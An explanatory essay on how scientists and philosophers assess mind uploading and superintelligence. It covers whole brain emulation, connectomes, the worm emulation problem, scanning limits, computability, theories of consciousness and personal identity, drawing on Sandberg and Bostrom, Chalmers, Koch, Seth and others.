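# How scientists treat mind uploading and superintelligence, and why serious researchers do not ignore them

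## The two proposals and what it means to take them seriously

Mind uploading is the proposed copying or transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and people who use the word usually mean a machine. Neither exists yet. Science fiction writers explored both ideas for decades, while a few established scientists argued for them in earnest or worked towards them.

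### Emulation, simulation and the connectome

Advocates of uploading most often propose whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means something stricter than "simulation".

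*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a newsletter essay from Preserving Hope, uses a games console to show how an emulator differs from a simulation. A laptop can run an emulator that reproduces the processor, memory and graphics hardware of a Nintendo 64. An old game plays on it as it did on the console, even in situations no player has ever reached, because the emulator reproduces the machinery that produced the game's behaviour. A weather simulation uses approximations that are coarser than the real processes in the atmosphere, so it predicts next week's temperature reasonably well but fails when forecasters push it much further out.

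A brain simulation is a computer model that captures some features of a brain and leaves others out. Neuroscientists routinely build such models and can learn a great deal about a circuit from a good one, without supposing that they have recreated the animal. A whole brain emulation would have to reproduce the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction between simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are also the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

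The strict version is hard to apply to brains because even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. The two authors reply that real brains are noisy anyway. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, nobody could tell its behaviour from something the original might have done. By this standard, an emulated person only has to do something the original could have done, even if the original would in fact have done something else.

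The distinction matters more now that software can imitate a person's writing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It does not simulate their activity. Most existing connectomes come from electron microscopy, which shows which neurons touch but reveals little about the transmitter chemicals and receptors that determine how a connection behaves. Some writers on uploading have still hoped that the wiring would be enough. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that this hope deserves a good deal of scepticism.

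### Superintelligence and human-level AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of the second proposal, superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He means an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from making scientific discoveries to dealing with people and judging wisely. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious.

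Human-level AI is a lower bar, and writers define it differently. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom counts a machine as human-level if it can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Researchers who survey AI experts ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prefer the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A machine could meet the first and third of these standards but fail the second because it does a few tasks badly. Experts who seem to disagree about dates may therefore be using different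 definitions, though Sarma and colleagues find that much disagreement remains even when the definition is fixed.

The argument that human-level machines would lead to superintelligence usually relies on the intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which machines improve their own design and soon far surpass people. The statistician I. J. Good set out this idea in 1965.

### From Bernal to Minsky

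Sandberg and Bostrom say the idea of uploading can perhaps be traced to a short 1929 book by J. D. Bernal. Bernal was a serious scientist. In *Worldly Devils*, the historian McCray (2015) describes him as a crystallographer and molecular biologist who had at least three protégés who won Nobel prizes.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal begins with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must choose between his body and his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive in a cylinder of fluid and wire its nerves to instruments and machines. Later, brains connect electrically to form compound minds that outlive their members. Finally, synthetic parts replace brain cells one at a time, and Bernal held that even this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". The scheme involves no computer, so it is a precursor to uploading rather than a proposal for it.

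Bernal wrote that surgery and biochemistry were too young for exact prediction and that readers should take his account of the altered body "rather as a fable". Three chapters later he gave the whole scheme, including the space colonies, "about an even chance" of happening in some form. A New Zealand newspaper, in *The Man of the Future*, called the book "briskly dogmatic".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the computer to the proposal. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), published by Harvard University Press, described an operation that writers on uploading have retold ever since, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) adapted it for a shorter piece. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The surgeon scans the first few millimetres, writes a program that models that layer, and adjusts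 it until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient then repeatedly presses and releases a button that switches from the layer to the program and back. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and moves down to the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's train of thought has never been interrupted.

The procedure is gradual in order to ease the worry that a copy would be somebody else, but this makes it poor engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the machine would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly, and that anyone with such technology could more easily take a dead brain apart and scan the pieces. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" in Moravec's scenarios and judged him highly knowledgeable.

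Technical work followed quickly. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis of brain emulation, a report on how researchers might reconstruct a brain using electron microscopes and image-analysis software. He predicted that a full analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by 2025 the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre.

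Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, expected people eventually to replace their brains altogether. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* in October 1994, he argued that the replacement would not need every detail of the original. Evolution has made each system in the body insensitive to most of what happens inside its parts, he reasoned, so a copy need only reproduce enough of each part's function to have the right effects on its neighbours. This argument rests on how organisms generally work, and it leaves open how much detail is enough. When Minsky tried his ideas out on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people he polled seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends told him they could use many centuries.

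### The 2008 roadmap

Until 2008, the literature on uploading consisted of a vivid surgical story and some scattered technical papers. That year, a document from the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre Bostrom founded at Oxford University, turned uploading into something like a research programme. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007) page records that the institute held a workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007 with specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. Moravec is not among the thirteen participants thanked in the document, but Merkle is, along with the economist Robin Hanson, who had written in 1994 about how copyable minds would affect an economy.

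Sandberg and Bostrom divide the task into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model. They also rank possible definitions of success.

| Level | What researchers would have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of one brain |
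| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined together |
| 3. Functional emulation | A running model with basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like one particular brain than any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a human role, such as a job |
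| 6b. Mind emulation | A model with conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A model that is a continuation of the original person |

Someone who hopes to survive death by uploading needs level 6c. An employer who wanted cheap labour would be content with 6a, and a laboratory studying sleep might stop at level 3. People often cite the roadmap in support of uploading, but its analysis stops at level 5 and so doesn't cover personal survival. It sets all of level 6 aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and the workshop behind it avoided questions of identity and ethics.

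*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* is also unusually open about its weak points. Sandberg and Bostrom follow the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should list the untested assumptions and the experiments that could refute them. Their list includes the assumptions that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour, and that one can copy a brain by understanding its components without understanding the whole. The most important assumption is scale separation, which means that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

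They asked the workshop participants where that level might lie. Most chose somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell, and they thought it would take scans that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The poll was informal and the participants had all accepted an invitation to talk about emulation, so it shows what enthusiasts thought they were aiming at more than what neuroscientists in general believed. The roadmap describes itself as a first draft.

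### Why the two ideas travelled together

Emulation was already an established part of the debate about machine intelligence when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book defines superintelligence much as he had in 1998, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of study notes on it, lists the five routes it considers: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. With emulation, engineers would copy the brain, the one example of general intelligence that already works. This appealed because, as Bostrom wrote in The Conversation, it would need very sophisticated technology "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

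The same estimate of the brain's computing power could be a starting point both for forecasting superintelligence and for studying whether uploading is feasible. In the 1980s Moravec calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the job of the human retina. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain. The multiplier was a compromise between the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina and the much larger ratio of their volumes. From the falling price of computing, he concluded that a supercomputer would reach ten trillion instructions per second in a little over twenty years. In 1998 Bostrom used a later, higher figure from Moravec, 10¹⁴ operations per second, as his low estimate for the brain. He based his high estimate of about 10¹⁷ on counts of neurons, synapses and signals.

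Moravec also had a personal reason to link uploading with superintelligence. He expected machines to overtake people and found the prospect disappointing, because long life would lose much of its point if humans spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". Uploading was his way of joining them. A copied mind could also run faster than the original, and Minsky estimated that half a minute might seem as long as a year to a mind working a million times faster than ours. On the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, *FAQ* called such a sped-up upload "weak superintelligence" and kept "strong" for a mind that was better in quality as well as faster. Bostrom also drew the connection in the other direction, listing uploading among the technologies that a superintelligence could quickly develop.

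None of this made emulation the most likely route. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a crude emulation with a distorted mind would probably arrive before a faithful one, and that attempts at even the crude version would probably lead first to AI that only borrowed ideas from the brain. In 2008 he and Sandberg had argued that emulation at least had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could tell how far off artificial intelligence was. AI has since advanced faster, and developers built today's systems without scanning anybody's brain. The two proposals now need to be judged separately, and a scientist can consistently be confident about one and dismissive of the other.

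### Six ways to take a proposal seriously

Taking either proposal seriously can mean finding it possible in principle, giving it a probability, discussing it in print, working on it, funding it, or asking governments to act on it. People switch between these meanings, so a newspaper reader who learns that a neuroscientist "takes uploading seriously" learns very little unless told which one is meant.

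Possibility in principle is the easiest claim to grant. Mandelbaum, in a paper devoted to doubts about emulation, accepts that nothing rules it out in advance unless the mind lies entirely outside the physical world. Someone who gives a probability commits to more, particularly if they attach a date. Bernal gave even odds to a whole bundle of changes and set no date, so no event could have shown him to be badly wrong. Mandelbaum reports that Sandberg put the chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 at 50 per cent, a forecast that people alive today will be able to check.

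Researchers can discuss a proposal in print without thinking it likely. Sandberg and Bostrom defended their study by arguing that even unlikely events deserve investigation if they would matter enough. Philosophers of science use the term "pursuit-worthiness" for whether an idea merits effort, which is a separate question from whether it is probably true.

It is harder to say who is working on uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the objectives of brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. Many in the larger group probably don't think of their work as emulation research. A biologist who maps a fly's brain to understand courtship, for example, produces a map that emulation researchers need, but may never have thought about emulation. Funding is also hard to classify, since a foundation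 that pays for a brain map may want it for medicine.

Researchers can ask governments to prepare for AGI without first being convinced that it will arrive early. Sarma and colleagues endorse no forecast of when AGI will arrive, yet they urge American agencies to prepare for several possibilities, including early arrival. Their reason is that defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

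Three invented scientists show how far apart these attitudes can be. One is a kidney physiologist who says over dinner that she would bet heavily on somebody uploading a human mind within two centuries. She has never written about the subject, reads nothing about it and would vote against a grant for it, because nothing she could do this decade would make any difference.

Her neighbour builds microscopes. He puts the chance of a human upload this century at one in fifty, but he has spent ten years on the scanning problem. If uploading works, the consequences will be enormous, and if it fails, his microscopes will still have helped other people learn about epilepsy. In a survey of probabilities, she would appear to be the believer, even though only he works in the field.

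The third researcher models insect nervous systems and hopes to see a true emulation of one before she retires. Journalists also call her for a scathing quote whenever a company claims to have done it already. There are real researchers like her. In 2026 the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", over a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food. Fly neuroscientists objected, some of them angrily. Eon had joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body, which came with controllers already trained to walk and groom. Preserving Hope argued that replacing the brain model with a script of three or four rules would have produced much the same video. It objected to the word "uploaded", but it expects a fly to be uploaded one day, after years more of recording from single neurons and testing models against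 the recordings.

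## The argument that a mind could be uploaded

Critics of uploading often reject different things. One doubts that microscopes will ever see enough of a brain. Another doubts that a computer could feel anything, and yet another grants both points and still thinks the patient would die on the table. Set out as an argument, the case for uploading has five premises:

1. A person's mind depends on the physical brain.
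2. Below some scale, the physical details make no difference to the mind.
3. Researchers can measure everything that matters at that scale and above it.
4. A computer can calculate how a brain with those measurements would behave.
5. Running the calculation produces a mind, and that mind is the same person.

If all five claims are true, uploading is possible, though perhaps only at enormous cost and in the distant future. A critic needs to refute only one, and most of the scientists below dispute one or two and accept the rest.

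### Brain, body and soul

The best evidence that memory and personality reside in the brain's structure is that they can survive a pause in brain activity. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, cite an operation in which surgeons deeply cool a patient and stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity ceases for a while, but long-term memory and personality remain largely intact. Some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories. Researchers have cryopreserved small worms and slices of rabbit brain, and signs of long-term memory survived.

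This matters for uploading because a scan captures the brain's structure, not its activity. If a mind depended on unbroken activity, scanning a dead brain could not recover it. Short-term memory probably does depend on such activity, so an upload might not remember the last moments before preservation. Several of the thirteen authors work for organisations that promote brain preservation, but the surgical evidence comes from ordinary hospital practice.

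None of this would persuade someone who believes in a soul that waits for the heart to restart. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 academic philosophers completed, 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32 per cent towards some form of non-physicalism. But a person can reject physicalism and still accept uploading. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes himself as a property dualist, someone who thinks that conscious experience is a further feature of the world beyond its physical features. He still defends uploading because he thinks that experience reliably follows the way a brain is organised, which is all the argument requires.

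Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, accepts that the mind is physical but thinks it extends beyond the brain. In *The Biological Mind*, he argues that brain, body, and environment together make us who we are. For example, glands outside the brain release steroid hormones that influence aggression and mood, and a map of the brain's wiring does not include these hormones.

Jasanoff's objection is strong against any plan to run a brain without a body. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum nevertheless treats embodiment as a small obstacle, since engineers who could copy a whole brain would find it far easier to add senses, limbs and a world to act in. Hormones would take more work, because the engineers would have to model the glands too. That makes the job bigger but not impossible. Jasanoff himself finds uploading hard to imagine but adds "never say never" in the McGovern Institute's *Can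 (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

### How much detail is enough

The premise about scale is the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap requires. The Brain Preservation Foundation, whose president is the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, promotes research on preserving brains. Its *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* supports the premise by arguing that the brain is too noisy, and has too many duplicated parts, to rely on the details of individual molecules. Memories also stay roughly intact over the years while many structures in the brain change, which supports this argument.

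Some evidence also comes from modelling single neurons. To simulate a neuron realistically, modellers divide it into as many as thousands of small compartments and calculate the electrical state of each. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that modellers can usually merge many of these compartments and preserve the neuron's responses. The errors grow gradually as the number of compartments falls.

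Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist then at MIT, emphasized wiring in his 2012 book *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are*. Its last chapters take a serious look at uploading, according to Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*. If wiring is enough for uploading, electron microscopes can already show the details that matter.

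Mandelbaum gives the most detailed argument that copying a brain's wiring would not be enough to upload a mind. Chemicals called neuromodulators, including serotonin and dopamine, spread through neural circuits and change how the neurons behave. They can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs that cause sleep, calm or hallucinations act within minutes, probably without changing any connections. So two brains with identical wiring could be in very different psychological states.

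Mandelbaum thinks this leaves supporters of uploading with an awkward choice: either consciousness depends on biological machinery as such, or the level of detail that matters is below the neuron. The second option keeps uploading possible in principle but makes it much harder. If the right level is individual molecules, he thinks uploading would be unworkable even in the fairly distant future.

The Brain Preservation Foundation answers that future models can include neuromodulators if they prove necessary. This works only if the list of necessary additions is finite. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a more radical view, in which everything from ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms into a cell) to brain-wide rhythms is so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. On that view, a model could not safely leave out any of these scales.

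Coupling alone doesn't prove this. Every molecule in the brain affects something, but an emulation only needs to include those whose omission would change more than the brain's ordinary noise does. Linssen and Koene, who work for a foundation that promotes uploading, suggest there may be no sharp threshold. Geneticists have linked hundreds of gene variants to intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect, and many small omissions from a brain model might add up in the same way. Linssen and Koene expect people to choose between cheaper and more faithful versions.

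Experiments could reveal a good deal about how much detail a simulated brain needs. In 2015 the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice discussed a large simulation of rat cortex from the Blue Brain Project, which modelled the firing of neurons with smooth, deterministic equations. They asked whether a good model would also need to include the random opening and closing of thousands of individual ion channels. They proposed an "imitation game", in which researchers run the same experiments on the model and on living tissue and check whether the responses match. This test would establish how much detail is needed to reproduce electrical activity, although memory might require more.

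### The worm problem

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of its nervous system, with roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, every attempt to emulate it faithfully has failed. Sceptics reasonably ask why anyone should then expect to emulate a human brain, which has tens of billions of neurons.

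Several groups have tried to simulate a worm. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, built one that can crawl. Its developers had electrical measurements for only a small fraction of the worm's ion channels and filled in the rest with data from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body but receive no sensory feedback from it. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added this feedback, and its worm wriggles through a simulated environment in a realistic zigzag. But it has 136 neurons and a single type of behaviour, whereas a real worm also sleeps, searches for food and learns which smells to avoid.

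The wiring diagram leaves out a lot of what the neurons do. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording from the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes the anatomy would not have predicted, because worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

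The diagram itself had faults. White's group assembled it from several animals, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) reports that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and describes wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex, so it isn't obvious which worm a faithful emulation should match.

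Another approach is to ignore the wiring and learn from recordings. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled neural activity from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict the activity that would follow. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from how the errors shrank as data accumulated, that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

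These results make it very hard to argue that a wiring diagram alone is enough. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who hopes to emulate the worm himself, draws the same conclusion. But the results are much weaker evidence that no method can emulate the worm. Researchers first used light to control its neurons in 2005, no group has yet recorded 90 per cent of the neurons at once, and modellers have had to piece together data from laboratories that were studying something else. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to work out its inputs and outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. A failure after that effort would weaken the case for uploading far more than the failures so far.

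The worm may also be a misleading test case. Few of its neurons are thought to fire the all-or-nothing spikes that human neurons use, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses. Wiring may explain more in other animals. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that an untrained model of a fly's wiring produced fly behaviour.

### Measuring a human brain

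Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, builds models of brain circuits. In a 2015 *New York Times* essay, he wrote that he saw no reason in principle why somebody could not reconstruct a working brain from its structure in the very far future. But he thought this would require so much detail that it might take "thousands or even millions of years".

Miller's reasons, as quoted in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), are that the fibres carrying a neuron's output vary in speed and reliability, that the branches receiving its input respond according to their shape and molecular make-up, and that all these parts keep adapting to experience. A wiring map might give the average strength of a connection, but the actual strength changes from moment to moment. He therefore suspects that an emulator would need the molecular state of every synapse,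 taken from a brain preserved at that level of detail.

Hayworth's foundation replied that emulation would resemble a "moon shot", a costly project lasting decades. It also argued that pumping chemical fixatives through the blood vessels can lock nearly all of a brain's molecules in place within minutes of death. So even if Miller is right about the detail, a fixed brain might still contain it. Hayworth had set up a prize for preserving a brain so well that researchers could trace every fibre with an electron microscope and the tissue would last a century. Researchers have since preserved the connectome in mammals by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically and then cools it to a glassy state.

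McKenzie and colleagues add that preservation need not be perfect. The levels of many molecules in the brain change together in groups, so a future scanner might estimate the damaged molecules from those that survive. The researchers want to preserve a connectome labelled with the important molecules, but they admit that neuroscientists disagree about which ones are important. The most direct way to settle this would be to read a memory out of a preserved brain, which nobody has done yet.

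Researchers record what neurons do in a living brain and map how they connect in a dead one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from large brains to cover only a small share of the cells for the foreseeable future. Uploading a human would therefore require working out how billions of cells behave from how they look, however good the microscopes. Nobody can do this reliably even in small animals. Linssen and Koene also point out that if synapses store memories, a program that misses some synapses while tracing the scan could give the upload amnesia.

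Miller and Hayworth agree about what is possible in principle but disagree about how long it would take, and neither has a calculation that would settle the question. Miller says millions of years, by which he means that it is hopelessly far off. The foundation expected reliable methods for preserving human brains within about a decade. In 2024 McKenzie and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet published a procedure that reliably preserves a whole human connectome.

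### Can a computer follow the dynamics?

Miguel Nicolelis goes further than Miller and says that a mind cannot be uploaded at all. He is a neuroscientist at Duke University who built the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paraplegic man wore to kick a ball at the opening of the 2014 World Cup. In *The Relativistic Brain*, he and Cicurel, a mathematician, argue that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, will ever simulate a human brain.

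Nicolelis explained his reasoning to the journalist Kathleen Miles in 2015. He said that brains came out of a long series of random evolutionary events that nobody could repeat, and that nobody can reverse-engineer something they have not built. He compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, which do not behave as equations predict. He also accused his opponents of misusing the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can compute. The thesis is about mathematical functions, and Nicolelis holds that some natural processes are not computable.

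The point about evolution is weak, because geneticists read genomes that nobody designed, and copying a structure doesn't require replaying its history. The comparison with the weather confuses simulating a chaotic system with forecasting it, and a computer can simulate one without being able to forecast it. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an emulated person only has to do something the original could have done.

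Nicolelis's complaint about the Church–Turing thesis is better. The thesis doesn't guarantee that everything in nature is computable, so his opponents are assuming that the brain is. Chalmers concedes that if a neuron does something no computer can calculate, an exact functional copy on a computer is impossible. But Nicolelis would need to identify such a process in the brain, and no one has. The equations that neuroscientists use for neurons are of an ordinary kind, which computers routinely solve to a good approximation.

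Some of his examples are also out of date. He told Miles that text composed by a computer would contain no metaphors or irony, but language models now produce both. This has little bearing on neurons, but it shows that computers can do one of the things he said they could not.

A digital simulation can only approximate a brain's continuous change, because it moves from one instant to the next in steps. Halving the length of these steps usually doubles the computing required, and nobody knows how short they would have to be before an emulated person was indistinguishable from the original. Scientists of similar standing can reach opposite conclusions from this. Winfried Denk, who invented a brain-mapping technique, thought in 2015 that a method for building a digital replica of someone's mind might exist in about 40 years.

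### Would anybody be home?

Suppose researchers succeed, and the model talks, jokes and remembers its childhood. Chalmers calls such a system a functional isomorph, meaning that every relevant part of the original brain has a counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. Functionalists think it would be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Biological theorists think consciousness requires living tissue. Chalmers admits that no one can explain how silicon could produce consciousness, but he says the same of neurons, so he sees no reason to favour either.

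His main argument is similar to Moravec's surgery. In his thought experiment, tiny machines replace a woman's neurons one at a time, and each machine responds exactly as the old cell did. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying throughout that she is conscious. Her experience could vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay.

If her consciousness vanished suddenly, a single replacement would have to be responsible. Chalmers divides that replacement into ten smaller ones, then divides whichever of those is responsible, and so on, until replacing one neuron or part of one would have to make the difference between a full inner life and none. He finds that extremely unlikely. If her consciousness faded instead, at some stage she might see only in black and white while describing sunsets as vividly as ever and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. He finds it hard to believe that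 a conscious, rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. The remaining possibility is that her consciousness stays, and if it lasts until the final neuron has been replaced, a complete upload is conscious too.

The argument is persuasive, but it assumes perfect replacement parts, so it does not support the earlier premises. It also relies on the judgement that such complete self-deception is implausible, and a biological theorist can reply that losing the right biology would produce this kind of self-deception. No outside observer could tell the difference, because the person's behaviour is the same either way.

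Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, reaches the optimistic conclusion with a different argument. His attention schema theory holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and that people report an inner awareness because the model represents the brain's activity that way. A computer that reproduced the model would hold the same beliefs about itself for the same reasons. On this theory nothing would be missing from the upload, though philosophers who think that experience is more than a belief about experience will feel that Graziano has explained only the belief.

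Koch, who proposed the imitation game for brain models, doubts that a model could be conscious even if it won. He defends integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated. The theory identifies consciousness with Φ, a measure of roughly how far the parts of a physical system constrain one another's past and future beyond what they would do separately. Φ depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. In an ordinary computer, each component directly affects only a few others, so Φ stays tiny even when the machine runs a perfect emulation of a brain. Koch compares such an emulation to a simulated black hole, which doesn't bend space around the computer.

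Chalmers replies to such comparisons that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, and the dispute is about which of the two consciousness resembles. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly argues that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious until someone specifies which causal organisation matters and whether the machine physically has it. Koch's theory does give an answer, under which an upload might still be conscious, because hardware whose circuits physically copied the brain's pattern of causes could have a high Φ. But nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, so his verdict on uploads rests on a theory that is hard to check.

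Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doesn't think different chips would be enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that computation is not sufficient and that consciousness depends instead on our nature as living organisms. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Alex O'Connor's introduction to an interview with Seth, mentions that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Supporters of emulation could add metabolism to the model, but Seth's deeper claim is that simulating it would not keep anything alive.

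Biological theories have some indirect experimental support. In a classic experiment, people glimpse three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then points to any one row, they can name three or four of its letters, but without a cue they can name only three or four of the whole twelve. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that they consciously saw all the letters but had access to only a few. That would be a problem for theories that equate consciousness with information being available for report, and Block thinks a biological theory explains the result better. Mandelbaum, who sets out the argument, says the biological theory is still very much viable but badly underspecified.

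The replies to Seth focus on that lack of detail. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If a machine could have them, they give no reason to rule out conscious machines. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and surprising abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can draw a firm line around what could be conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) proposes using biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness, which would turn a dispute over doctrine into a research question.

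Philosophers are no more united than neuroscientists. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, with 33 per cent support. Dualism had 22 per cent, and the theory that mental states are identical to brain states had 13 per cent.

### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a machine that scans the brain of a man called Dave without harming it. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave has the obvious claim to Dave's house and friends, and most people would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy.

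If the same scan destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be exactly the same as when the brain survived, with the same memories and the same program. If he wasn't Dave while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn him into Dave. So destructive uploading looks like death followed by the creation of a digital twin.

One response is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. DigiDave then counts as Dave only when BioDave is gone, so whether Dave survives as DigiDave depends on what happens to another body. Chalmers prefers a reply that he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If surgeons could put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies and both halves worked, neither resulting person would have a better claim to be the original. Parfit argued that the person survives as both in the sense worth caring about, and that strict identity is not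 what matters in such a case. Dave might likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave.

Gradual replacement suggests that Dave could survive destructive uploading, which the earlier argument classed as death. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing one per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. After the first month he is surely still Dave, and it is difficult to name a later month in which a one per cent change killed him. Anyone who names one faces the same question about smaller steps, down to a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying. Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over a few hours, then minutes, then seconds, and, at the limit, all at once, which is destructive uploading.

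The two arguments can't both be right. A critic of the gradual argument can compare it to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns the heap into something else, yet the heap eventually disappears. Perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave gradually ceases to exist. Or perhaps the intermediate stages matter, as they seem to when a ship's owners replace it plank by plank, in which case uploading Dave too quickly could kill him. Some philosophers reverse the argument and conclude that if instant uploading is fatal, gradual uploading is also fatal, but slower.

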